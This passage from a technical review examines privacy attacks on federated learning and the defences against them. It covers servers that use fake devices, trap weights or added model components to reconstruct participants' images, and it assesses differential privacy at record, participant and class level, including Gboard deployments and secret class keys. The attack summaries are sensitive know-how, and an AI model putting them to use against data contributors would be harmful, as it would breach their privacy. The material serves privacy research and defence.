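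Suppose the 100 participants together aim to add noise with standard deviation 5C. If one unit of data can change the total by at most C, ε is about 0.7 for one round, with δ at 0.00001. If only the victim is honest, only the victim's share of the noise, about 0.5C, can be relied on, and ε rises to about 10. The factor e^ε in the limit on reconstruction then rises from about 2 to about 20,000. The guarantee of distributed differential privacy still holds when most participants are honest, but this case violates that assumption.

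A large company could realistically carry out this attack. Google researchers once added 189 of their own devices to the training of the company's phone keyboard for a research project. Boenisch and colleagues suggest that a few colluding employees could also do it. They would only need to misuse the system in a few rounds, so the final model would still work well.

In the experiments, the server also used trap weights to separate the victim's images. In one test with 50 participants, each with a batch of 20 images, the server could individually extract 87% of the victim's images when all the other participants were fake. (The paper's text gives 95%.) This fell to 40% with ten honest participants, including the victim, and to zero with 40. Many of the extracted images were very noisy, but the same image often appeared in the gradients of several neurons, sometimes up to 70 out of 1,000. The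 server grouped similar copies and averaged them, which cancelled part of the noise.

Clipping gave limited protection because it bounds the length of a whole layer's gradient, not the contribution of each neuron. Boenisch and colleagues added an output for an invented class, as in the 2017 attack, and connected it strongly to only a tenth of the neurons. These neurons had large gradients and the rest had small ones, so the total could stay below the clipping bound and a few images were reconstructed clearly.

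Most of these tests used very weak noise. The intended total noise was 0.1C, which gives an ε of about 92 for a single round even if everyone is honest. With 100 participants, the victim's share of the noise alone gives an ε of about 5,400. The images therefore do not show how much a server could recover from a system with a strong intended guarantee. But the victim's share shrinks as more devices take part. A total of 1C split among 10,000 participants would leave the victim with the same share, although the server would need 9,999 fake devices.

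Even if every device proved that it had added its noise, the server could subtract the noise from the fake devices, because it controls them and knows what they added. Participants would need to know that the other devices belong to real people, and a public register of devices does not help if the server can add fake ones to it. Another solution would be a cryptographic protocol that generates the full noise jointly without anyone learning it, but Boenisch and colleagues knew of none that was practical for gradients with so many entries.

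A server can also try to defeat secure aggregation by sending the victim a normal model and the other, honest participants models that produce gradients of zero. The total then contains only the victim's gradient. With distributed noise, however, the other participants still add their shares, so the victim keeps the intended protection.

### Noise that each participant adds

Under local differential privacy, the victim adds the full noise of σC, so the guarantee holds even if the server and all the other participants work together. Boenisch and colleagues recommend that people either use local differential privacy or take part only when they trust the server. The noise can greatly reduce accuracy. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier system in which it reduced accuracy by as much as 24% with ε = 10 and 52% with ε = 1.

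You et al. present an attack that reconstructs images despite local noise with a stated ε of 10. The server adds several components to the model. One cuts out the main object in each photo and sets the background to zero, so that clipping shrinks the gradient less. Another sends each image through a single neuron where possible. A third repeats the same bias gradient 500 times, so that the server can average away most of its noise before dividing the weight gradient by it.

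The tests used batches of 16 images from four datasets. The reconstructions had a PSNR of 27 to 30 decibels, compared with about 8 for random images and at most about 12 for other attacks. Their structural similarity scores were between 0.84 and 0.88, where 1 means identical. These scores compare the reconstructions with photos whose backgrounds the model had already removed, and a few of the images were unrecognizable.

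Clipping alone did not help at all, because it shrinks the weight and bias gradients by the same factor, which cancels out when the attacker divides one by the other. Adding noise without clipping helped little, because the unclipped gradients were so large compared with the noise.

The stated ε does not match the noise, however. You and colleagues set the standard deviation to

2cC / (mε)

with a constant c of 1, a clipping bound C of 10, m = 1,000 records and ε = 10. The result is 0.002. Dividing by m makes sense if each record contributes only a thousandth of the update, but here the participant computes its gradient on just 16 images and clips the gradient of the whole batch to a length of 10. Even if each image contributed only a sixteenth of that length, its contribution would be 0.625, more than 300 times the noise. Noise that small gives an ε of roughly 50,000. The δ of 0.01 is also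 too large for 1,000 records.

The privacy guarantee is misapplied here, so the attack does not show that an attacker can reconstruct photos from updates with a valid ε of 10. But the formula comes from earlier work on federated learning, so the attack is a useful warning about systems that copy it.

Gong and colleagues also report that ARES remains effective against differential privacy. A valid guarantee with a small ε holds whatever weights the attacker chooses, so an attacker can accurately reconstruct many different records only if the noise is too weak to provide that guarantee.

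Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested a correctly noised gradient, but only against a passive attacker. They tried to reconstruct an MNIST digit from its gradient under three kinds of training. Without privacy protection, the reconstruction's structural similarity to the original was close to 1. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the attack produced only meaningless noise. This result is consistent with the limit on reconstruction. However, one failed attack on one kind of simple image is weak evidence, especially because the search is so unreliable.

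The third method, called PDP-SGD, gave no visible protection, and the reconstruction was almost the same as without privacy. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues find this surprising because they believe that the method formally satisfies differential privacy. But the formula they used only adds a penalty to the loss:

new loss = loss + κ × (sum of θᵢ² xᵢ²)

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the inputs and κ for a constant. Nothing in this formula is random. With the same model, two different images will generally produce different gradients every time, so an observer can tell them apart with certainty. The gradients therefore have no differential privacy guarantee at any finite ε, which is why the attack succeeded.

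In a separate test, they measured what DP-SGD costs in accuracy when a model has to recognize photos of hot dogs. The cost was small for networks that others had already trained on large image collections:

| Network | No privacy | DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained from scratch | 58.4% | 56.2% |
| ResNet50, pre-trained | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| DINOv2, pre-trained | 97.2% | 96.4% |

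They trained each network on a single party's data and, for the pre-trained ones, adjusted only the final layer.

### Checking the model before training on it

A participant could try to detect a manipulated model and refuse to train on it. Added components are the easiest sign to look for, if the participants agreed on the network's structure in advance. This check would catch the attack by You and colleagues but not ARES, which leaves the structure unchanged.

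Manipulated weights are harder to recognize because nobody knows exactly what the next model should look like. Training is partly random and depends on data that a participant cannot see. On phones, the server also selects each device only occasionally, so its owner sees just a few versions of the model. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that ordinary federated learning has no foolproof way to tell manipulated weights from honestly trained ones.

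Some attacks are easier for participants to detect than others. In the hyperplane attack, the server sends the same participant dozens of models that differ only in their biases and give every class nearly the same probability. A participant that kept earlier versions could notice that the model was not learning. Trap weights are harder to detect because they can reveal images in a single round, and poor performance in one early round is not unusual.

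The final model's accuracy does not reveal the attack either. In an experiment by You and colleagues that attacked one of 50 participants in every round, a ResNet18 network reached 67.28% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.24% without the attack. The server ignored the victims' updates and almost switched off the added components for everyone else.

Publishing every version of the shared model would let participants check that they had all received the same one, which would expose a server that sends a different model to its victim. If the server sent everyone the same manipulated model, someone would still have to recognize the manipulation. Publication would also give outsiders access to every intermediate model.

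All of these checks require software that the participant can trust. On phones, the company that runs the server often also writes the program that trains the model, clips the gradients and adds the noise. Phone owners usually cannot inspect this program, so Boenisch and colleagues recommend making it open source. Otherwise, even local differential privacy depends on trusting the company to add the noise it promises.

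## Protecting whole participants or classes

Record-level noise can stop an attacker from recovering one photo, but not from learning what all of a participant's photos have in common. Participant-level differential privacy limits both, because it hides whether the participant took part. Google uses it to train keyboard models on millions of phones, but the noise usually ruins a model trained by only a few dozen hospitals. Two narrower defences protect individual classes. Class-level differential privacy scales the noise to a whole class, and secret class keys keep attackers from computing the score of a class they do not own.

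### Clipping a whole update

DP-SGD clips the gradient of each training example. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, applied the same idea to federated averaging and clipped everything a participant sends in a round:

1. The server selects each participant at random with probability q, which gives n participants on average.
2. Each selected participant trains on its own data for many steps, then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones.
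3. It clips this difference to a maximum length C.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates and divides by n.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/n to every parameter of the average and applies the result to the shared model.

One participant can move the average by at most C/n, however many photos it holds. The server divides by the expected number of participants rather than the actual number, because an extra participant would otherwise change the divisor as well as the sum. The moments accountant then adds up the privacy loss over all rounds.

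Relying instead on record-level noise and group privacy would give a much weaker guarantee. In the experiments by McMahan and colleagues, each person contributed 1,600 words, so ε for a whole person could be 1,600 times as large as ε for a single word.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose only Alice has photos of herself, and an attacker would have a 0.1% chance of generating a recognizable likeness of her if she stayed out of the training. If she takes part, the chance is at most e^ε × 0.1%, plus δ. Ignoring δ, this bound is 0.27% with ε = 1 and about 11% with ε = 4.7, but with ε = 8 it exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the chance. The bound also holds against an attacker who invents a class, because clipping still caps the size of the updates from Alice's phone at C. An attacker who doesn't clip their own updates can damage the model but cannot weaken the protection of honest participants.

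For property inference, the relevant budget is 2ε. An attacker who wants to know whether Bob's photos show people with glasses has to distinguish two versions of Bob's data, and swapping one version for the other amounts to removing one participant and adding another. With δ = 0, the attacker could still be right up to 88% of the time at ε = 1 and up to 73% at ε = 0.5.

The same guarantee limits how well the shared model can learn to recognize Alice. In the 2017 experiment, each of the 40 honest participants held one person's photos, so a small participant-level ε would have stopped the attack only by making the classifier useless for those 40 faces. Participant-level differential privacy suits tasks where people's data is similar, such as predicting the next word in a message.

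Participant-level differential privacy does not hide a trait that many participants share. If 500 people have photos of the same singer, removing one person leaves 499, and the privacy budget for the whole group is up to 500 times as large. Alice has a similar problem if her friends also have photos of her, because the guarantee for her phone does not cover the photos on theirs.

### Why the number of participants matters

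The noise has standard deviation σC/n in each of d parameters, so its total length is about σC√d / n. With 100,000 parameters and σ = 1, this gives

30 participants: 316C / 30 = 10.5C

10,000 participants: 316C / 10,000 = 0.03C

The average of the clipped updates is at most C long. With 30 participants, the noise is therefore at least 10.5 times as long as the average, but with 10,000 it can be a small fraction of the average's length.

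DP-SGD can learn despite noise that is longer than the signal, because the noise partly cancels over many steps. But if all 30 participants take part in every round, running more rounds doesn't help. Over T rounds, the updates add up to a length of at most TC, and the noise adds up to σC√(dT) / n. To keep the overall guarantee fixed, σ must grow in proportion to √T, so both lengths grow in proportion to T and their ratio stays the same. With ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, the accumulated noise is at least 6.3 times as long as the accumulated updates, however long training lasts. With about 190 participants, the two lengths would be equal if all the updates pointed in the same direction, but real updates don't.

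Melis and colleagues tried the algorithm on a gender classifier with up to 30 participants, and the model did not converge for any number they tested. They concluded that participant-level differential privacy probably needs at least thousands of participants for reasonable accuracy. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, independently developed a similar method and also found that it needs many participants to keep the loss of accuracy small.

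Naseri and colleagues reported fairly accurate models with only four participants and a participant-level ε of 5.8, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Even for a network with only 100,000 parameters, the noise vector should have been about 60 times as long as the updates, so their stated ε may be too low.

McMahan and colleagues had far more participants: they trained a model to predict the next word in posts by 763,430 Reddit users. With σ = 1 and 5,000 users per round, the noise across the model's 1.35 million parameters is only 0.23 times the clipping bound. With 100 users per round, it would be about 11.6 times the bound, and they found that this much noise destroyed the model's accuracy.

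A large population also lets the server choose different users each round. A user takes part in fewer than 1% of the rounds on average, which greatly reduces the privacy budget that each round uses. After about 5,000 rounds, the privacy guarantee was ε = 4.6 with δ = 10⁻⁹. The private model predicted 17.5% of words correctly, compared with 17.6% for the model without noise or clipping.

The main drawback was computation, which rose by a factor of about 60 because each round involved so many users. To save time, the researchers estimated the accuracy of private training instead of running it in full. They trained with 100 users per round at the noise level that 5,000 users would need. In a separate check at another noise level, runs with 100 and 1,250 users per round gave almost identical accuracy.

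### Millions of phones

Hitaj and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it was not yet clear how to build a real collaborative learning system with this kind of protection. Google has since done so for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 models that help predict and correct what people type. By July 2025, all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data had differential privacy guarantees, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025).

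Phones can take part only while charging and on a suitable connection, so Google's server could not select them uniformly at random as the 2017 algorithm requires. Xu and colleagues instead used DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of updates. Its privacy guarantee depends on how often one phone can contribute and how many rounds pass between its contributions. After taking part, a phone waits for a set period, such as two or six days, before it becomes eligible again.

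The table combines their figures with later ones from *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024). All ε values use δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The phone counts are 2023 estimates, and the models are used for slightly different tasks.

| Model | Phones available | Phones per round | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in Portugal, 2023 | 0.8 million | 6,500 | 9.56 |
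| Spanish in Spain, 2022 | 4.2 million | 6,500 | 8.9 |
| Spanish in Spain, 2023 | 4.2 million | 6,500 | 5.37 |
| Spanish in Spain, 2024 | 4.2 million | 6,500 | 3.42 |
| Russian in Russia, 2023 | 6.6 million | 6,500 | 5.13 |
| Portuguese in Brazil, 2024 | 16.6 million | over 12,000 | 0.994 |

Larger populations generally allow stronger guarantees, but the method matters too. In Spain, ε fell from 8.9 to 5.37 largely because phones waited six days between contributions instead of one, and then to 3.42 because of a better algorithm. For the Brazilian model, each phone could take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

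These guarantees did not make the keyboard noticeably worse. In a live test in the United States, Xu and colleagues compared a private model with an earlier one that had no differential privacy. People chose the private model's suggestions 0.39% less often, but it predicted the next word 0.11% more accurately. Pre-training on public web text cut the number of private training rounds needed by about 1,000.

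Google's newest system collects encrypted data before training starts, so it can spread each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. In one comparison by Daly and colleagues, each phone contributed at most three times in 5,000 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Under the old system, a phone could contribute eight times, as few as 561 rounds apart. The old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 instead of 5.16 for the same privacy guarantee.

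Daly and colleagues report the privacy loss as a number ρ, from a related definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy. A standard formula converts it into an upper limit on ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

The value of ρ for an English model fell from 0.641 to 0.215, which lowers the limit on ε from about 8.3 to 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, typing speed and the number of corrections stayed about the same.

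The limit on what one phone can reveal is strict at ε = 0.994 but loose at ε = 9.56. The guarantee covers a single phone, so it is weaker for someone who types on two. In the older system, users had to trust Google's server to add the noise. Phones could add it themselves under local differential privacy, but *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes this as impractical for protecting whole users.

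### Small groups of hospitals

Results for hospitals are much worse. In *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging*, Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested participant-level noise on two tasks. In the first, they divided 25,000 brain scans among 20 simulated hospitals and trained a model to detect bleeding. In the second, they treated six real collections of prostate scans as separate hospitals and trained a model to outline the prostate.

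The table shows AUC for the first task and, for the second, the Dice score, which measures how well the predicted outline overlaps with the correct one. In the last column, each hospital acts as several smaller participants.

| Task | Stated ε | No noise | Whole hospitals | Split hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleeding | 246 | 90.9% | 70.4% | 82.4% |
| Brain bleeding | 37 | 90.9% | 66.8% | 80.8% |
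| Prostate outline | 597 | 87.7% | 41.4% | 70.6% |
| Prostate outline | 119 | 87.7% | 13.6% | 58.1% |

Even budgets far too large to guarantee meaningful privacy caused severe losses. Splitting the hospitals helped because the server divided the same noise by a larger number of participants. The guarantee then covers only one part of a hospital, although Jiang and colleagues argue that splitting preserves it. A hospital split into four parts can move the sum by 4C instead of C, so a noise multiplier of 1 is effectively 0.25 for the whole hospital. The improvement therefore comes at least partly from weaker protection.

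Many medical projects protect individual records instead. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) calculates that, with five hospital care units, protecting whole participants would give an ε between 100,000 and 1,000,000. More noise would reduce ε, but the model could then hardly learn. The study therefore uses DP-SGD, as does *HIV-PrivFed*, which trains a model on data from 13 European cities to identify people at high risk of HIV. These guarantees limit membership inference about a patient, but they do not hide how common a disease is in one care unit or city.

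A more promising approach is to train fewer parameters. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so noise for a final layer with 1,000 parameters is a tenth as long as noise for a network with 100,000. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) tested participant-level protection with 96 institutions. Models trained from scratch did no better than guessing, but the method worked when training started from a pre-trained network and adjusted only a small final part.

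Rangwala and colleagues also studied systems in which institutions send updates to a regional server, which forwards only the regional total. An institution in a large region is partly protected by its neighbours' noise, so it can add less itself. With ε = 0.99, adjusting the noise to the size of each region raised accuracy by up to 14.8 percentage points on images and 12.2 on text. The adjustment made no difference when all the regions were equally exposed. However, the regional server still sees each institution's update separately, and institutions in large regions have less protection from it because they add less noise. The researchers also assume that the attacker follows the protocol and only observes.

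Three hospitals, like those that trained the skin cancer model, are still far too few to train a whole network with strong participant-level protection. Starting from a public pre-trained model could reduce the number of parameters they need to train, but the noise would remain 32 times as large with three participants as with 96.

### Noise scaled to a whole class

Hitaj and colleagues also mentioned class-level differential privacy, in which neighbouring datasets differ by all the records of one class. Unlike participant-level differential privacy, it would protect a class such as the digit 3 even if 100 participants each had some 3s. They did not provide an algorithm or test the idea.

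In one possible algorithm, each participant would compute a separate update for each class and clip it to length C. If 100 participants held the same class, that class could change the sum by 100C, so the noise would have to be 100 times as large as for a class that only one participant holds. The server would also need to know how many participants hold each class, or at least an upper limit.

The larger problem is that a classifier has to learn its classes. Adding 3s to the training data can raise a model's accuracy on them from 1% to 90% only if the class-level ε is at least ln 90, or about 4.5, with δ at zero. The same ε would also allow an attacker to raise the chance of generating a recognizable 3 from 1% to 90%. Because the same bound applies to both outcomes, any class-level guarantee strong enough to rule out reconstruction would also keep the model from recognizing the class well.

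Class-level protection could still make sense if a system has thousands of classes and the shared network only has to learn what they have in common. For example, a face recognition system might have 10,000 phones, each holding its owner's photos. The shared network could learn which features distinguish faces in general, while each phone keeps the numbers that represent its owner's face. Every class would belong to one participant, so class-level and participant-level differential privacy would be the same.

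### Secret class keys

Sariyildiz and colleagues keep class information private without adding noise. Their defence targets the step in the 2017 attack where the attacker uses the shared model's score for a class to train its generator.

Before training, each participant creates a random list of numbers, called a class key, for each of its own classes. The participant keeps these keys secret. As in the method by Yu and colleagues, the shared network converts an image x into a list φ(x) of the same length, and the score for class c is

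score = φ(x) · ψ_c

where ψ_c is the key. Both lists have length 1 as vectors, so the score is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A participant trains the network to move φ(x) towards the right key for each of its images. Without Alice's key, an attacker cannot compute her score.

Participants can keep classes apart without seeing each other's keys, because two long random keys are almost always nearly at right angles. The typical overlap between two keys is about 0.09 with 128 numbers in each key and about 0.008 with 16,384. To avoid adding millions of trainable parameters for such long keys, Sariyildiz and colleagues end the network with a random layer that stays fixed during training. Unlike in Yu and colleagues' method, the server does not hold the keys.

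The researchers tested the defence on MNIST digits and the AT&T faces. When they gave the attacker the exact key for a class, the attack worked as well as on an ordinary classifier. They then gave the attacker keys at various distances from the real one, on a scale where two keys at right angles are about 1.4 apart. The generated digits became unrecognizable at a distance of 0.5 and the faces at about 1.1.

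In the most realistic test, five participants shared the MNIST data, and all of them acted as attackers, guessing keys of 16,384 numbers at random. A separate digit classifier recognized none of the generated images. Shorter keys were less secure. With keys of 128 numbers, an attacker on the face data could not choose its target, but its generator still tended to produce a face that probably belonged to one of the real classes.

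The defence has little effect on accuracy. All participants reached at least 95% on the faces, but the fixed layer usually slowed training on the digits. When the researchers trained on pooled data with fixed keys, accuracy was 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 73.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.0% and 74.2% for ordinary training. Two participants can also hold the same class under different keys, and the network then learns to place that class's images between the two keys.

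But secret keys offer no formal privacy guarantee, and an attacker may be able to work them out. Training moves φ(x) towards the key, so anyone who has a typical 3 can put it through the trained network and get a list close to the key for 3s. This is less useful against Alice, since the attacker would need a photo of her or of someone the network confuses with her. The victim's updates may also reveal something about its keys, because they push the network's output towards those keys. Sariyildiz and colleagues write that an attacker has no signal that would help it guess a key, but the three sets of experiments did not include either attack.

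The keys also protect classes only during training. If the participants want a classifier that covers everyone's classes, they have to publish the keys at the end. An attacker can then compute every score and try to invert the finished model. It can also use the keys on any earlier versions of the model it saved, though by then it can no longer influence what the victim's updates reveal. If the participants keep their keys secret, each can recognize only its own classes, but all can still use the shared network to extract features from images.
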